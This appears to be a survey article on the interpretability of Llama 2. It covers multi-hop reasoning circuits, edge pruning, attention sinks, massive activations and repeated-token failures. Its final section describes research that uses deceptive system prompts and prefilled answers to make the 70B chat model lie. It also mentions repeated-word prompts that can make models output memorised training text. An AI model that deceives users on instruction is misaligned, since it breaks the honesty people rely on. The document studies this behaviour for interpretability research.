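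Four hundred heads are 40% of the model's total, and all the MLP layers stayed in place, so this circuit is too large for a person to follow. Counting connections instead of heads would give a different measure of size. The score also distinguishes poorly between heads, since nearly half of them, 475, scored between 0.305 and 0.315.

Even more oddly, Dutta and colleagues had to keep heads with unusually low scores as well as high ones, because accuracy depended on how far a head's score was from the average. A low score means that restoring the head repaired less of the damage than restoring others did. If such heads are important, the score must not capture everything they do. Keeping 400 random heads instead would show how much the score helps in choosing them.

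### Linking one name to another

To infer that Max is a tumpus, the model has to connect "lempus" with "tumpus". Dutta and colleagues tested for this connection with probes. They took two words from a puzzle and joined the residual-stream vectors at their positions into one vector. From this vector, the probes classified whether the puzzle linked the words ("A is B"), denied the link ("A is not B") or left them unrelated. They trained the probes on 28,392 pairs and tested them on 9,204 pairs with different invented words.

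A linear probe failed, but a four-layer network succeeded. Its accuracy rose from the first layer of Llama 2, peaked between layers 10 and 15, and then declined. Adding solved examples to the prompt didn't raise its peak accuracy, so the model seems to link the words just by reading the statements.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that information moves between the words in a non-linear way. However, the linear probe could have failed for a simpler reason. For words with vectors $x_A$ and $x_B$, a linear probe's score for "linked" is

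$$s(A, B) = u \cdot x_A + v \cdot x_B + b$$

which is a separate score for each word plus a constant. Suppose a puzzle links $A_1$ with $B_1$ and $A_2$ with $B_2$. Swapping the partners leaves the total unchanged:

$$s(A_1, B_1) + s(A_2, B_2) = s(A_1, B_2) + s(A_2, B_1)$$

The probe therefore can't score both real pairs above a threshold and both mismatched pairs below it, even if the model stores the link very simply, for example by copying A's name into B's vector. The failure shows only that recognising a link requires comparing the two vectors.

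A four-layer network can make this comparison, but it might work out the relation itself rather than read it from Llama 2's vectors. The rise in accuracy across Llama 2's layers is better evidence than the accuracy at any one layer. The network is equally powerful at every layer of Llama 2, so the improvement must come from changes in the vectors.

### Two routes to the same word

Dutta and colleagues next looked for the heads that write the answer. They applied the model's output layer to each head's output at the last position and checked whether the answer was the most likely token. Every subtask had several such heads, all at or after layer 16 of 32. Heads in this half also more often favoured a word that follows the current one somewhere in the prompt.

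This method could miss heads in early layers, where Wendler and colleagues also found almost nothing readable with the logit lens. But Dumas and colleagues also found a change at about layer 16 of the same 7B model in their patching experiments on translation, which makes it more likely that the change halfway through the network is real.

One of Dutta and colleagues' examples shows where the answer-writing heads get their information. In the puzzle, jompuses are wooden, impuses are jompuses and Stella is an impus. The model has already written that Stella is an impus and that an impus is a jompus, and its output now ends in "Stella is". The next word should be "jompus", which the tokenizer splits into "j", "om" and "pus", so the heads only have to produce "j".

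The researchers traced the answer backwards:

1. They found three heads whose output at the final "is" favours "j".
2. For each head, they found the position it attends to most and used the output layer to read what the vector there contains.
3. They looked for earlier heads that had written this content, then repeated the procedure for those heads until they reached the first layer or the first token.

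In the trace, four heads read "j" from the question and four read it from the sentence the model had just written, so the answer can arrive by two routes in parallel. In subtask 1 of the same puzzle, the model hadn't yet written the answer, and eight heads read it from the question.

Across the puzzles, attention heads read the answer from text the model had already generated in subtasks 4, 5, 8 and 9. Some heads also read it from the solved examples, which can mislead the model because the same invented word plays a different role there. These heads were mostly in the first half of the network, and fewer of them appeared as the response progressed.

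Dutta and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses the steps it writes. The trace shows that heads attend to those steps and that the heads' outputs match the answer. But they traced a model with between 46% and 65% of its heads already removed, and followed only the largest attention weight of each head. They also didn't test whether the answer depends on either route. One test would be to block the four heads that read the generated text, although other components might compensate. Another would be to change "jompus" to a different creature in the generated text and see which word the model follows.

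The two routes may not be two different ways of reasoning, as Dutta and colleagues suggest they are. Both copies of "jompus" come just after "impus is", so a head could find either one the same way, by linking Stella to "impus" and attending to what follows that word.

In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) overstate this evidence. They cite the study for a "functional rift" in which a model solves a problem directly from the question while also following its written steps. In the study, the term refers to the change around layer 16, and reading "jompus" from the question still requires the link from Stella to impus.

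The broader claim that models use several pathways at once has more support. One study in the survey found that models do arithmetic with many simple rules of thumb instead of one procedure. Another found that they can make a mistake in a written step and still reach the right answer without correcting the text. Pan and colleagues also describe work on Llama 2 that identified MLP neurons holding partial results in arithmetic, such as carried digits. Dutta and colleagues' puzzles required little computation of this kind.

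### Combining two facts silently

Unlike the puzzles, questions about real people and places require stored knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the 7B, 13B and 70B models on 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The first hop is to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, whom they call the bridge entity. The second is to recall that his mother's name is Lula.

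For the first hop, they measured how strongly the model recalls the bridge entity. They applied the logit lens to the vector $x^l$ at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and took the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then checked whether recall was higher than with a similar prompt that doesn't describe him, which named either a different song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or a different relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'").

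For the second hop, they nudged $x^l$ in the direction that increases recall of Stevie Wonder. If the model uses this information, its output should move closer to what it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". With $p_2$ and $p_1$ for the output probabilities on the two-hop and one-hop prompts, and $H$ for cross-entropy, which is smaller when two distributions agree, they measured closeness by

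$$-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2)$$

The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the best layer.

| Test | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with another song or other starting point | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First hop, compared with another relation | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second hop | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

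Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. This could help explain an earlier finding by other researchers that as models get larger, their ability to recall single facts improves faster than their ability to combine them.

In the 7B model, both hops succeeded together in at most 46% of prompts with the first comparison and 38% with the second. Chance is 25%, but if the two tests were independent, we would expect both to succeed at rates of about $0.71 \times 0.64 \approx 0.45$ and $0.63 \times 0.64 \approx 0.40$. This comparison is rough because the best layers may differ between tests, but the combined figures seem to add little to the separate ones.

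The results varied widely between types of question. For prompts about the founder of the university that someone attended, the second hop succeeded in over 80% of cases at all three model sizes. For the 70B model, Yang and colleagues found what they count as strong evidence for the full two-hop process in 12 of the 52 question types.

The second-hop test measures only the direction of the change in the output, so a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. It also doesn't measure whether the model answers correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore claim only that this pathway exists, and say it may not be the main one determining the answer. Pan and colleagues summarise the result as Llama 2 reliably recalling the bridge entity but often failing to use it. The 7B model passes the recall test 71% of the time, when chance is 50%, so "reliably" is too strong.

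### Where each hop happens

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, compared two-step questions that models answer correctly with ones they get wrong even though they get both of the facts needed right when asked separately. The models included Llama 2 7B and 13B, but not 70B. In their main example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the answer is Yoko Ono, and the bridge entity, which links the two facts, is John Lennon.

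The researchers tried to remove questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. If the model also gave "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", they dropped the question. The final tests on the 7B model used 388 questions that it answered correctly and 351 that it didn't.

The researchers read the vectors with Patchscopes, a method that has the model describe its own activation in words. They insert a vector into another prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder "x". If the vector encodes John Lennon, the model may continue with his name and a description. Unlike the logit lens, Patchscopes can return a whole name, and it works better than the logit lens in early layers.

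The table shows how often Patchscopes found each person, and the average layer at which that person first appeared.

| Model and result | Lennon, at "Imagine" | Lennon, at the last position | Ono, at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| 7B, wrong | 41%, layer 9.1 | 36%, layer 16.4 | 47%, layer 17.5 |
| 13B, correct | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
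| 13B, wrong | 48%, layer 7.4 | 37%, layer 17.9 | 33%, layer 16.9 |

(Lennon and Ono stand for the bridge entity and the answer in all the questions.)

The first hop thus appears in the early layers, at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, and the answer appears around the middle of the network, at the last position. Biran and colleagues also looked for information passing between the two positions. In one test they blocked the last position from attending to "Imagine" for seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. With this test or one of two others, they detected a transfer in 86% of correct answers in the 7B, at layer 12.8 on average, and in 82% in the 13B, at layer 15.5 on average.

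MLP layers contribute more here than in the puzzles about invented creatures. When the 13B model answered correctly, an MLP layer's contribution favoured the final answer token in 68.5% of cases, while an attention layer's contribution did so in 28.8%.

The order in the table broadly fits a two-step process, but in the 13B, Lennon appears at the last position later, on average, than Ono does. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they neither refute the process nor show that the bridge entity arrives before the model looks up the answer. In the 7B, Patchscopes found the right answer at the last position in 47% of the questions that the model got wrong. Some failures must therefore happen after the second hop, unless Patchscopes is finding answers too easily with its three attempts for every pair of layers.

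### Sending a vector back to an earlier layer

*Hopping Too Late* suggests that the failures occur because the second step starts too late, and a transformer can't return to an earlier layer. If the 7B model identifies John Lennon at layer 9 and his name reaches the last position around layer 13, only later layers can supply his spouse's name there. If that fact were stored mainly in layer 10, that layer would already have run at the last position before Lennon's name arrived.

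Biran and colleagues tested this by back-patching. They ran a question, saved the vector at one position after a late layer, then ran the same question again and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This lets the early layers process information that was previously available only in later layers. The table shows how many of the wrong answers they could correct this way.

| Model | Vector moved at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") | Vector moved at the last position |
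|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 36.1% |

The often-quoted figure of 66% comes from Pythia 6.9B, a model from a different family. All these figures count a question as repaired if any combination of source and target layer produces the right answer. The 7B model's 32 layers allow 496 combinations, and the 13B model allows 780. With that many attempts, some changes might produce the right answer by luck. Testing the same number of random changes of similar size would show how often this happens.

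The successes follow a pattern that luck alone would not explain. At the last position in the 13B, back-patching worked best from upper layers into lower ones, as expected if the early layers contain the missing fact. The other evidence that models fail because they resolve the first hop too late is weaker in Llama 2. Biran and colleagues report that models generally resolve the first hop later when they fail. In Llama 3 8B the difference was three layers, but in Llama 2 7B it was only 0.2, and in the 13B the first hop was resolved slightly earlier in the failures.

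Later studies in Pan and colleagues' survey support the idea that depth limits silent reasoning. Some find that a model needs a minimum number of layers to combine a given number of facts. In 2025 Yu and colleagues substantially improved accuracy on two-hop questions by giving lower layers access to what higher layers had computed at other positions. However, their analysis attributes many of the errors to the model recalling the bridge entity so strongly in late layers that it outweighs the correct answer, rather than to a lack of depth. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, which tested the 7B base model, also found intermediate results in the middle layers, and attributes failures to the model not forming these results or using them properly. The studies agree that the process has stages, but they differ on which stage usually fails.

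Writing out the intermediate steps avoids the problem of depth. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name re-enters the network at the first layer, and every layer can act on it. Biran and colleagues note that writing out the steps would be far more effective than back-patching if the goal were only to get correct answers.

### Shortcuts and longer chains

A model may answer a two-hop question correctly without reasoning. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" appear together in many documents, so a model could learn to associate them directly. Biran and colleagues' filter catches some of these cases, but not those where only the full wording of the question triggers the association.

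In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to exclude shortcuts by searching about 4.8 billion documents. They kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared in the same document, which left 7,232. They also removed cases where a model could guess the answer from part of the question. They then tested 41 models, none of them Llama 2, and measured how often each one answered correctly without written steps when it could recall both facts.

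The best models did so in only about 8% of cases. On similar questions without these precautions, success rates were about three times as high on average across the models, so earlier tests may have greatly overstated this ability. But the result depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o succeeded in 82.6% and 84.5% of cases when it was a country, but in 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in the year someone was born. The overall figure mostly reflects the difficult year questions, because they make up about 96% of the total and only 166 questions involve countries.

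This agrees with the uneven results for Llama 2, which showed strong evidence of two hops for some types of question and almost none for others. Larger models were also only slightly better at combining facts without written steps, which agrees with the weak effect of model size on the second hop. Writing out the steps made a much greater difference. GPT-4o combined the facts in 92.8% of cases when it wrote out the steps and 7.6% when it did not.

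Yang and colleagues also found evidence from OLMo 7B that a model as small as Llama 2 7B can combine facts without a shortcut. They had OLMo's complete training data and confirmed that the starting point and answer had never appeared together in it. Of 110 questions for which OLMo learned both facts, it answered 13 correctly at some point in training. For 12 of the 13, it learned the single facts before the combination.

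The claim that hops follow one another through the layers has held up less well for longer chains. Biran and colleagues expected questions with three or more hops to work similarly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, again using Patchscopes, on GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B with questions of up to four hops. For two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at the starting name at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer appeared at the last position at layer 10.1. For four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

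Liu and colleagues propose that early MLP layers recall many related facts at once, including some from later hops, and that attention layers then select among them. When they replaced early activations near the end of the question with values from a corrupted run, the correct answer became less likely, so the early recall affects the output. This recall may be partly guesswork, because a question that ends by asking for a continent has few possible answers. Liu and colleagues selected questions for which the model knew each fact, but they did not rule out guessing. They did not test Llama 2, so the order of the hops in its longer chains remains unknown.

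## How much of the model does one task use?

Dutta and colleagues retained over 90% of Llama 2 7B's accuracy on their puzzles with only about 400 of its 1,024 attention heads, which suggests that a single task needs much of the model. In a 13B descendant of Llama 2, another method reproduced most of the model's answers to logic questions with about 0.03% of its connections. These results are compatible because the first counts attention heads and the second counts connections. Both also depend on what counts as using a component. Some heads add almost nothing on most texts. A few enormous activations carry hardly any information about the input, yet the model fails without them.

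### Tracing a prediction backwards

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, find the active part of a model from a single forward pass, without changing any activations. They treat the computation as a graph whose nodes are the residual-stream vectors at each position, one after each attention block and one after each MLP layer. An edge is anything that adds to a node: the earlier vector at the same position, an MLP layer's output, or what one head brings from one position. Each node is therefore the sum of its incoming edges, $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, and an edge scores highly if it is close to that sum:

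$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose three edges contribute $(4, 1)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The sum is $(4, 2)$, which has size 6, and the three contributions are at distances 1, 4 and 7 from the sum. The proximities are 5, 2 and 0, so the importances are 0.71, 0.29 and 0.

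The algorithm then builds the graph from the top down:

1. Start at the final vector, from which the model predicts the next token.
2. Score every edge into that node and keep those above a threshold, which was 0.01 for Llama 2.
3. Move to the nodes at the other end of the kept edges and repeat until reaching the embeddings.

This took 5 seconds for 50 prompts on GPT-2 Small, compared with the 8 minutes reported for ACDC. The method needs no corrupted prompt, so it works on any text. It also avoids self-repair, the tendency of other components to compensate when a researcher removes one.

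However, the score measures how much of a vector an edge supplies, not whether the prediction depends on it. In the example above, the edge that works against the total scores zero, although removing it would change the vector. Like an attribution graph, the method also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can't explain why a head attended where it did.

Ferrando and Voita checked the method on GPT-2 Small with prompts in which John gives something to Mary. The routes contained most of the heads that earlier patching experiments had found, along with several that appeared for almost every prompt. These extra heads disappeared from the results when the researchers compared the scores with those for prompts naming three different people. Patching between the two kinds of prompt would therefore miss them.

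### General and specialised heads

On 1,000 sentences of web text, the most important heads in many layers of Llama 2 7B had simple functions. Ferrando and Voita call a head a previous-token head if, in at least 70% of cases, more than half of its influence comes from the token just before. The model has several of these, and almost all are by far the most important heads in their layers. Other important heads, in the lower layers, merge the pieces of a split word by bringing information from its earlier pieces to its later ones, and they contribute almost nothing at the first piece.

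The heads that matter also depend on the kind of text. Ferrando and Voita ran the same model on code, arithmetic, and sentences in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish. The heads important for addition scored among the lowest on web text and differed from those important for code or non-English text. Addition and subtraction mostly used the same heads, but a few were active for only one of the two.

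The researchers broke down each specialised head's combined value and output matrix into its main directions, then applied the model's output layer to those directions to see what the head writes. Head 17 of layer 19, a code head, promotes "return" and "function". Head 25 of layer 17, another code head, has separate directions for file names, Apple software, Java and Android. These results agree with when the heads are active, but the researchers did not remove the heads to test whether the model needs them.

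Ferrando and Voita found attention heads specialised for non-English text in general but none for a single language. They suggest this is because the training data contained too little text in each non-English language. Tang and colleagues, however, found neurons in Llama 2 that matter mainly for one or two languages. The two results could both be right, since Ferrando and Voita scored each MLP layer as a whole and could not have detected specialised neurons within it.

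### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning instead tests a circuit by running it. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give every edge in the model a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and train the masks while the model's weights stay fixed. (An edge here connects two components and covers all positions at once.) The procedure has five steps:

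1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer, run the full model on the corrupted version, and save every component's output.
2. Run the original prompt, but keep the components' outputs in a list instead of adding them into a single residual stream. Each later component can then receive its own mixture of earlier outputs.
3. Build the input to component $i$ from the clean outputs $y_j$ and the corrupted outputs $\tilde{y}_j$, according to the masks $z_{ji}$:

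$$\text{input}_i = \sum_j \big(z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\big)$$

4. Adjust the masks by gradient descent to minimise

$$D_{KL}(p_{\text{model}} \,\|\, p_{\text{circuit}}) + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

5. Round each mask to 0 or 1. The edges with a mask of 1 form the circuit.

The first term of the loss keeps the circuit's output close to the full model's. In the other terms, $s$ is the share of edges removed so far, $t$ is a target that rises during training, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ grow when $s$ is below $t$. For the largest experiment, Bhaskar and colleagues raised the target to 1.2, which no circuit can reach, so that the pressure to remove edges never stopped. They also gave each component its own mask, which can switch off all its outgoing edges together. Without these masks, it was hard to reach very small circuits through training.

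The table compares three methods on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 Small, with 96.6% of the edges removed. Lower divergence is better.

| Method | Divergence, 200 prompts | Time | Divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | – |
| Attribution patching of edges | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

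Attribution patching scores each edge as if the others stayed in place. Edge Pruning trains the masks for all edges together, so it can account for edges that matter only in combination. It also exactly recovered the known circuits in two tiny transformers compiled from written programs.

### A circuit in CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to the instruction-tuned CodeLlama-13B, which is over 100 times larger than GPT-2 Small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". The prompt contained either an instruction or three solved examples (few-shot prompting). They found a circuit for each type of prompt and tested both circuits on both types.

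| Edges kept | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Same answer as full model, instruction | Same answer as full model, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,041 (instruction circuit) | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| 1,464 (few-shot circuit) | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| 653 (shared by both) | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

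The two circuits contain 0.027% and 0.038% of the model's edges. Their accuracy is close to the full model's, but their answers differ from its answers more often than the gap in accuracy suggests. The instruction circuit is 2.75 points less accurate than the full model but gives a different answer on a tenth of the prompts.

The shared edges make up 62.7% of the smaller circuit, whereas two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one edge on average. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that much of the same mechanism works in both settings, and the results of swapping the circuits support this. When they ran the method 12 times on the same GPT-2 task, changing only the random starting values, pairs of circuits generally shared 50% to 70% of their combined edges. The two CodeLlama circuits share 35% of theirs, so some of the difference between them may come from the search rather than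 the prompts, and the true overlap may be higher. Repeated runs on CodeLlama could test this, though each CodeLlama run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 graphics cards.

The circuits also don't show that the model could do the task with 1,041 edges alone. The other edges still carry values from the corrupted run, so they supply any information the two prompts share, such as that the answer should be "True" or "False".

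Bhaskar and colleagues concede that even circuits this sparse are hard to interpret in full, but they describe one small part of the few-shot circuit. Head 16 of layer 8 attends from an operator, such as "and", to the word before it. Head 24 of layer 10 attends from the next operand back to the operator and reads what the first head wrote there. Together the two heads might compute the value of "a and b". The pattern also appears when "a" is a long bracketed expression, so the researchers conjecture, but did not test, that the model guesses the expression's value and checks the guess later.

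### Why a share of edges differs from a share of heads

In a network where any component can feed any later one, the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. If a researcher kept 40% of the heads and every edge between them, about $0.4^2 = 16\%$ of the edges between heads would remain. The share of edges kept is therefore smaller than the share of heads kept, even when nobody prunes individual edges.

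When individual edges are pruned, the share of edges left doesn't determine the share of components involved. In CodeLlama-13B, a circuit of 1,041 edges, or 0.027% of the total, could involve anywhere from 2% to 63% of the model's 1,640 components (1,600 heads and 40 MLP layers). The upper limit is 1,041 components, because each needs at least one outgoing edge to affect the output. The lower limit is 27, because 27 heads in different layers have 1,053 possible edges between them, with three per pair for the query, key and value inputs.

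The number of edges is also a poor measure of how much computation happens at each end of an edge. Each edge carries a vector of 5,120 numbers, and an edge into an MLP layer reaches all 13,824 of that layer's neurons. Dutta and colleagues likewise left every MLP layer in place when they counted attention heads. To compare the two studies, researchers would need to run both methods on the same model and task and count the same units.

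### Attention sinks and massive activations

Ferrando and Voita found that in Llama 2 7B, the vector for the first full stop in a text passes through most of the network with almost no contribution from any head or MLP layer. Later tokens attend to it as if it were the start of the text. This happens even when the full stop doesn't end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas".

In many heads, most of the attention goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Xiao and colleagues named this pattern an attention sink in 2023. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so they have to go somewhere even when no token has useful information.

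These tokens also have extreme values in their vectors. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found at most four such values among about 40,000 activations in a middle layer of Llama 2 7B. The largest was about 2,600, while the median activation size was 0.2. The extreme values always occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In the 13B model they occur in two other dimensions and only at the first token. In the 70B model they can exceed 15,000 and also occur at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

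Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what these values do by changing them once, in the layer where they first appear, and letting the rest of the model run normally. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over five sets of questions.

| Massive activations | 7B, perplexity | 7B, accuracy | 13B, perplexity | 13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
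| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. Massive activations are thus an example of the near-constant contributions that make zero ablation misleading, since the model works with them fixed at their average values but not at zero.

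### Where the extreme values come from

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the values in Llama 2 7B to the MLP in the second layer. For the dimensions with massive activations, the two projections that the MLP multiplies point in almost the same direction $s$, so the output in dimension $k$ is roughly

$$\text{MLP}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\, (s \cdot x)^2$$

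with a very large $\lambda_k$. If a vector extends twice as far along $s$, the output is four times as large. Most vectors have almost no component along $s$. The affected dimensions share the same direction, which explains why they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions. The values then stay in the residual stream until an MLP near the end of the network adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

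The first token triggers this because it can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a fixed linear function of its own vector, and adding that output moves the vector towards $s$. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary produce massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, with the same effect. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrow the trigger to a single number in the MLP's input, at a position fixed for each model.

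Before each attention block, the model then divides each token's vector by its root mean square. With average values of 2,557 and −1,507 in two of the 4,096 dimensions, the divisor is about 46. The two large values become 55 and −33, and an ordinary value of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. The rescaled vectors of all such tokens are almost the same, so each head computes nearly the same key for them. Many heads have learned queries that match this key, which makes these tokens attention sinks.

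*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also concludes that sinks follow from this collapse to a nearly constant vector. Massive activations help produce sinks in Llama 2, but models can also form sinks without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style 7B models from scratch on 100 billion tokens. When they added another rescaling step after each block, the largest activations fell from 3,818 to 520, but the measured frequency of attention sinks hardly changed (46.0% to 44.7%). When they instead replaced the rescaling with a different operation, the largest activations fell to 153 and sinks became more common (61.0%). Neither change made the models worse at predicting text.

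Massive activations also occur in newer models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations in Gemma 3 exceeded 65,536, roughly the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold, and caused numerical errors.

### Why repeating a word can break the model

When a user asks a language model to repeat one word many times, the model sometimes drifts into unrelated text after starting correctly. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure in Llama 2 7B to the mechanism that marks the first token.

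The first attention layer has no direct signal for which token comes first. Rotation affects only queries and keys, so identical tokens have identical value vectors $v$ there. For a word repeated many times, a head's output is

$$\sum_j a_j v_j \approx v \sum_j a_j = v$$

because the weights sum to one and the few other words in the prompt receive a shrinking share of them. A first token, which attends only to itself, also gives exactly $v$. After enough repetitions, the layer can't tell a repeated word from the start of a text.

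Yona and colleagues found two neurons in the second layer, numbers 7890 and 10411, that produce large vectors at the first token. After about 1,000 repetitions of a word, the same neurons respond to it and turn its later copies into attention sinks. Setting the neurons to zero made the vectors much smaller at both the first token and the repeated ones. Repeating a word this way can also make some models output text memorised in training, although how this happens remains unclear.

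The researchers then fixed the problem by holding neuron 7890 at its second-token value for the rest of the prompt, which leaves the sink at the first token in place. The patched model's scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point. The explanation is incomplete, since repeating some words, including "dust", does not create sinks. Other models have similar neurons, but the way Llama 2's first layer marks the first token appears to be unique to it.

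### Heads that are active only on some texts

If a sink lets a head do nothing, the same head might be active on one kind of text and idle on another. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found a clear example in the Llama 2 7B base model. On Wikipedia articles, head 25 of layer 16 attends mostly to the first token. The value vectors of sink tokens are very small, so the head adds little to the residual stream, and the researchers call it dormant. On code from GitHub, it attends to other tokens. When they set its output to zero, the model became much worse at predicting code, while its predictions on Wikipedia hardly changed. (Ferrando and Voita's code head 25 of layer 17 may be the same head under a different numbering of layers.)

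Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer model on an artificial task to explain how such heads could develop. After any of three particular characters, the model had to copy the character just before it. Everywhere else, it had to predict the next character based on which pairs of characters were common. The MLP learned the common pairs. The attention head learned to copy, and it attended to the start token whenever there was nothing to copy.

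Two effects in training reinforced each other. Attending to a token with a small value vector does little harm, so the head learned to attend to the start token more when it had nothing to copy. The more attention that token received, the more training shrank its value vector. The researchers saw the same combination when OLMo 7B was trained, which, unlike Llama 2, has public intermediate versions.

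### Effects on probing and patching

In an ablation sweep, head 25 of layer 16 would appear useless on Wikipedia text but important on code. A list of important heads therefore applies only to the kind of text used to make it. Attention weights are also a poor guide to which heads matter. In their traces, Dutta and colleagues followed the largest attention weight, but in a dormant head that weight is on the first token, from which the head copies almost nothing.

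Massive activations can make patching miss a real dependence or show a misleading effect. They are nearly the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so copying them across has no effect, even though the model fails without them. In the 7B model, where they occur also depends on the position of the first full stop or line break. If only one of the two prompts has its first full stop at the patched position, copying the whole vector creates or removes an attention sink. Any later head that uses the sink may then change its output, and a researcher could mistake this for an effect of the information under study.

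Probes face a related problem, because the work on truth and on news headlines read the vectors at a full stop. For a single short statement in the 7B, this is the first full stop, so the vector contains massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 141 for the largest one across varied texts. Suppose a researcher averages 500 true and 500 false statements with that much variation. By chance alone, the two averages would typically differ in this dimension by about

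$$141 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{500} + \tfrac{1}{500}} \approx 9$$

which is some 45 times the size of an ordinary activation. A difference-of-means probe would then point mostly along a dimension that has nothing to do with truth, while logistic regression could learn to give it little weight.

Template statements probably vary less than web text, so the real distortion may be smaller. The distortion might still help explain why Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probe did worse than other probes only in the 7B, since the 13B has no massive activations at full stops. A researcher could test this by leaving out dimensions 1415 and 2533 and refitting the probe.

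## What happens inside the chat model when it is told to lie or withhold an answer?

Most of the experiments so far concern a model giving its best answer. A chat model can also get a question wrong that it normally gets right, because someone has told it to lie, forbidden the correct word, or doubted an answer it has already given. These cases suit activation patching because the prompts that lead to the wrong and right answers can be nearly the same. Researchers studied all three cases in Llama 2 chat models in 2023 and 2024.

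### Making the 70B chat model lie

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) needed statements that the 70B chat model almost certainly knew to be true or false, so that ignorance would be an unlikely reason for a wrong answer. They took Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences on six topics, asked the much smaller 7B chat model to judge each one truthfully, and kept only those it judged correctly with a probability above 0.85.

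Each prompt combined a system prompt, which sets out how the model should behave, with a user message asking whether a statement was true or false. In most cases the researchers also wrote the first words of the model's answer. The honest system prompt was Llama 2's standard one, which asks for helpful, safe and honest answers. One of the lying prompts described the model as "an incorrect, lying, and deceitful artificial intelligence". Others were a single line, such as one telling the model to answer "in a deceptive manner".

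Writing the start of the model's answer for it made a large difference. Without this, a model told to lie answered "False!" straight away for true statements, but for false ones it tended to begin with filler such as "That's simple! Of course the statement is true". Campbell and colleagues compared only the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word, so the model appeared to lie only about true statements. Starting the answer with "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely" removed much of this bias. With the best prompts, accuracy was above 95% in honest runs and below 5% in lying runs.

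A model that answered at random would score about 50%. To score below 5%, a model has to distinguish true statements from false ones and give the opposite answer. The 7B and 13B chat models did this poorly with the same prompts, so the experiments on internal activations cover only the 70B model.

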